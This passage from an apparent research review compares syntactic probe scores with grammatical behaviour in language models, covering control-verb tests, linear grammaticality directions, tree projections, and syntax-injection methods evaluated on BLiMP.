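|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, answering questions | promise | 0.250 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3-14B, choosing a paraphrase | tell | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-14B, choosing a paraphrase | promise | 0.583 | 1.000 |

All three rows are for instruction-tuned models. The small model did much worse than chance on "promise" sentences, which suggests that it tended to choose the nearest noun. The 14-billion-parameter model was almost always right on "tell" sentences but only slightly better than chance on "promise" sentences, even though a probe could pick the right noun every time.

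The gap in the first row is inflated because the probe's accuracy is the best over all layers and several combinations of words. When Lu and colleagues tested the probes on verbs held out of training, the probes for the smaller models did badly on "promise" sentences, so these probes had probably learned which verb goes with which answer. The probe for the 14-billion-parameter model passed this test, which makes the last row the best evidence that a model can encode the relation but fail to act on it. However, all of these probes pick out one noun and do not recover a tree.

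Lu and colleagues also tried steering the models along the direction the probe found, but this had no effect. The models' answers evidently did not depend on that direction, at least where the team applied it.

#### Grammaticality without a tree

A model might also distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones using a signal that is not a tree. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, looked for such a signal in 25 left-to-right models. They averaged the final-layer hidden states at the end of grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. A sentence counts as grammatical if its hidden state lies on the grammatical side.

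They fitted the direction on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. The direction worked on 13% of the test sets in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94% in a model with 14 billion. It did not just measure how probable a sentence was, since average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model when they fitted it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones.

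Li and Kim also used the direction to choose between the sentences in each minimal pair. In small models, it was up to 13.4 points less accurate than the usual comparison of probabilities, but in some large ones it was up to 6.9 points more accurate. The direction was more accurate on some test sets in nearly every model, while comparing probabilities was more accurate on others.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with a trained linear classifier. They made the ungrammatical sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words in ordinary text. The classifier outperformed sentence probability on BLiMP and two other English benchmarks, and its scores correlated only weakly with probability. It did worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, so it was not simply detecting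 odd meanings.

BLiMP accuracy therefore does not capture all the grammatical information in a model, which could weaken its correlation with any probe's scores. But neither study shows where the signal comes from. A model could compute it from a tree or from many separate cues, and Li and Kim point out that nobody has yet linked this direction to representations of sentence structure.

#### Trees other than the annotators'

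Syntactic probes look for Universal Dependencies trees, so they could miss a hierarchy that a model organizes differently. In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) measured tree structure without annotated trees. They reasoned that if a model builds a sentence strictly from the bottom up, its vector for "the cat" should not depend on the words around that phrase. They computed the vector for every stretch of words twice, once normally and once with attention to the surrounding words blocked. They then assigned each sentence the tree whose phrase vectors changed least, and scored the model by how much better this tree did than random ones.

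The researchers trained small transformers on three tasks, such as turning sentences into logical formulas. On two of the tasks, the trees gradually came closer to the correct ones, while a supervised probe's score levelled off early. They also tested how well the models handled new combinations of familiar words. On two tasks, the tree measures predicted this better than accuracy on ordinary test sentences did.

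A measure of hierarchy can therefore predict behaviour in some settings, but these correlations compare training stages of the same kind of model, not 32 different models. When Murty and colleagues instead trained encoders to fill in masked words on two of the small datasets, none developed trees that increasingly matched the correct syntax, so the result may not extend to language models.

### Adding syntax to a model

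If better syntactic representations improve a model's grammar, adding syntax to the model should raise both its probe scores and its accuracy on minimal pairs. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* reports that both rose. An external parser divides each sentence into nested phrases. At every layer, additional attention heads let tokens attend to vectors for phrases that are already complete, and a learned gate controls how much each head adds to the hidden state. Training on multiple-choice questions updates only these new components.

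| Version | BLiMP, Qwen-2.5-7B (%) | BLiMP, Llama-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.58 | 79.95 |
| Further training without trees | 80.87 | 80.70 |
| Further training with trees | 83.12 | 84.61 |

UUAS rose as well. For Qwen, further training alone produced half of the improvement on BLiMP. The version with trees also had 1.55 billion trainable parameters, compared with 10 million for the version without. But extra capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because the modified model evidently depends on getting sensible trees. Qwen's accuracy was 78.25% with a weaker parser, 74.36% with random trees and 60.55% with permuted trees.

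This still does not show that the rise in UUAS caused the rise in accuracy. The new attention heads write information from the parser into the hidden states, where a probe may read it back. The same information could improve the model's predictions through directions that the probe does not use. The added trees would then raise both scores without either affecting the other. The parser also processes the whole sentence before the model has predicted it, so the shape of the tree may contain information about later words. Even if the modified model uses the parser's trees, the original model may not have used its own.

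*Tree-Planted Transformers* (2024) avoids some of these problems by using trees only in the training loss, so the model gets no help from a parser during testing. Models trained this way did better on SyntaxGym, another collection of grammatical tests, than models trained without trees or with random ones. This is better evidence that learning syntactic structure can improve a model's grammar, but it doesn't show that it always will. When Chen and colleagues rewarded BERT for attending along dependency links, its accuracy on BLiMP stayed the same.

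Researchers could test whether the structure a probe detects causes the gains in Qwen and Llama by erasing the probe's directions from the modified models and running BLiMP again. If accuracy fell to the level of models trained further without trees, and erasing other directions with as much variation did not have this effect, the two improvements would be causally connected.
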